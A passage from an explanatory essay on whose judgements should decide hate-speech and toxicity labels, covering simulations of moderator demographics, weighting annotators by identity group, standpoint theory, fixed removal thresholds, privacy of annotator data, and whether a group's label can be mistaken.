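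Groups saw larger reductions in toxicity when more of the moderators shared their identity. As the share of male moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that matched the US population narrowed most of the gaps, but Black and LGB users still got the smallest reductions. LGB users caught up with others only when about 40% of the moderators were LGB, or about 70% when decisions were made by a majority vote of five moderators.

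Part of the effect may be an artifact of the simulation, because with about five ratings per comment, a Black moderator will often be the only Black person who rated it. Unless the simulation excludes the moderator's own rating, the moderator's decision on such a comment will automatically match what "Black users" found toxic. The versions with several moderators should mostly avoid this problem, and they show the same pattern, but they rely on a model's predictions of how people would have judged comments they never saw. The measure also doesn't show how much speech the moderators removed for each reduction. The simulation is still good evidence that proportional representation doesn't guarantee equal results.

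One justification for giving more weight to the target group is that its members bear the harm. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who proposes studying injustice from the point of view of those who suffer it. This argument holds even if they know no more than anyone else.

The other justification is that they know more. It comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) sets out its three main claims:

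1. What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
2. A standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people achieve by reflecting together on oppression and resisting it.
3. The standpoints of marginalised groups can give people better knowledge of some subjects.

A Black woman with such a standpoint might recognise that "strong Black woman" can be a harmful stereotype when others hear only a compliment. *Subjective Isms?* (2024) goes further and treats recognising hate as an ability that training and detailed guidelines can't give to people without the relevant experience. It cites a study that found White annotators much less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. But measuring competence requires correct answers, so a result like this alone can't settle who should supply them.

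Projects most often overlook the second claim. Being Black or a woman makes someone more likely to have the relevant standpoint but doesn't guarantee it, and outsiders can acquire it too. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* therefore recommends working with community leaders and advocacy groups instead of only recruiting more people from the right demographic. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) adds that whether a standpoint gives better knowledge depends on the context and can be tested. So giving the target group all the weight is at best a rough way to apply the theory.

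The target-group rule also requires knowing which group a comment targets. Gupta and colleagues' detector misclassified 16% of the examples about Asian people as being about White people. Under this rule, White annotators' judgements would have decided those cases. A comment that targets nobody, or two groups at once, needs some other rule.

A platform can instead fix its policy in advance. It might remove a comment only when the combined probability exceeds 0.7, or whenever any one group's probability exceeds 0.75. In the example, the first policy would keep the comment under equal weights, and the second would remove it. People who favour this approach value its predictability, because users can read the rule before they post and the platform can't choose weights afterwards to get the answer it wants. However, a fixed policy still favours somebody's judgement, so the platform should have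 to explain how it chose the numbers.

There is also a case for dropping the weights and using one common standard. People who share a space need to know what they may say in it, and nobody can follow four groups' standards at once. With a common standard, the same words would get the same treatment whoever objected to them. Some rules, such as a ban on threats, also shouldn't depend on how many people mind. Supporters of a common standard can write it down and use group labels to find out which groups it fails, so they don't have to accept the majority's taste. A common standard is less necessary where people can choose their own filters.

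Whose labels should decide depends largely on what the annotators were asked. In ModelCitizens, they judged whether a post would be toxic to the target group. Members of that group are the obvious authority on their own reactions, so Suvarna and colleagues treat their ratings as correct. Whether a platform should remove the post is a different question, because removal also affects its author and everyone who might want to read it.

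### Objections to group labels

A single label per group hides disagreement among its members, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* warns. The weighting rule can reduce this problem because it uses probabilities, so a group split 60 to 40 contributes 0.6 instead of a flat "toxic". But the rule still doesn't represent the dissenting 40% separately, and it can't show whether they have something in common, such as a religion or a generation.

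*One person's label may represent a whole group.* Small groups often have only one or two labels per item, and weighting can give those labels a large influence on the result. Suppose 16 people label a comment: ten White annotators, three Latino, two Black and one Asian. If opinions vary about equally within each group, weighting by population shares like those in the example gives a result about as precise as 16 equally weighted people would. Weighting the groups equally gives a result only about as precise as eight people would, because the one Asian annotator's label gets a quarter of the total weight. If the comment targets Black people and only Black annotators decide, the result depends on two people.

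A project can recruit more annotators from the small groups and limit a group's weight until it has enough labels. But annotators recruited to label hate speech have to read attacks on their own group, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting minority groups' opinions can burden them unfairly if they don't get a better service in return.

*Group labels require sensitive data.* A project has to record each annotator's race, age or sexual orientation, and a combination of several attributes may identify a person. Group labels can also reveal individual answers. If only one annotator in her seventies labelled a comment, the published label for her age group is her own answer. Gupta and colleagues reduce the risk by using only membership of a broad group, without individual profiles or surveys. They also call for consent where applicable and for limits on discriminatory profiling. A project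 could ask about only the attributes it will use and withhold labels based on fewer than, say, five people, although withholding labels hides the smallest groups again. Fleisig and colleagues mention community-led ownership of data as another option, as in the movement for indigenous data sovereignty.

The hardest objection to answer is that prejudice can pass as a group's view. If a project put people who endorse racist beliefs in their own group, a model like NUTMEG could infer "not offensive" as the group's label for anti-Black posts and give its members high competence because they agree with each other. *Subjective Isms?* adds that some people recognise hate but choose to ignore it for political reasons.

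Using a single label for everyone doesn't remove prejudice. If most annotators share a prejudice, the consensus label will reflect it, and annotators who disagree will be rated less competent. Separate labels at least make the prejudice visible, and recording a group's view doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A platform can give a prejudiced group no weight, but someone then has to decide which views are prejudice, and the same power could be used to silence an unpopular minority. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could misuse the weights to favour groups that are already privileged, and say it should disclose the weights.

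### Can a group label be mistaken?

A group label can be a mistaken estimate. If two careless annotators make it look as though people in their seventies don't mind the grandma comment, asking 50 more people of that age would expose the error, and nobody would need special authority to correct it.

A group can also lack information. Suppose most people in their seventies call a comment harmless because they don't know that a number in it is a neo-Nazi code. If they would change their answer on learning this, their original label was wrong by their own standards. Anyone who knows the code could point it out, whatever their age. Outsiders may make the opposite mistake with a reclaimed slur, calling it hateful until they learn who wrote it and for whom.

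Whether a group can be wrong when it has all the facts and has thought about them is harder to say, and depends on what the label means. The group can't be wrong about a label that means "people like us find this offensive", because its considered reaction is what makes the label true. But it can be wrong about a label that means "this is hateful" or "this does harm", since people have often sincerely denied that their treatment of others was harmful, and members of a mistreated group may accept a stereotype about themselves. Fleisig and colleagues argue, however, that some items have no true label, either because the instructions are too vague or because reasonable people who understand them still differ.

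If such a mistake is possible, counting more votes won't reveal it. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* recommends asking annotators to justify their labels and showing them the reasons given by people who disagree. A judgement that rests on a false belief or a bad argument would then count for less, and one that different people reach through independent reasoning would count for more. The paper also says that not every minority position deserves to be preserved.

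This lets outsiders challenge a group's label without outvoting it, since they have to offer a reason that its members can examine. It also lets a single member challenge the rest of the group. The discussion would have to be separate from pay and scores, or people might give way for the same reason that the contributors in *Auditing the Auditors* seem to have. If a group hears the objections and keeps its answer, the project should keep that answer as the group's label. Whoever overrules it when deciding what to remove can then explain the decision in their own name.
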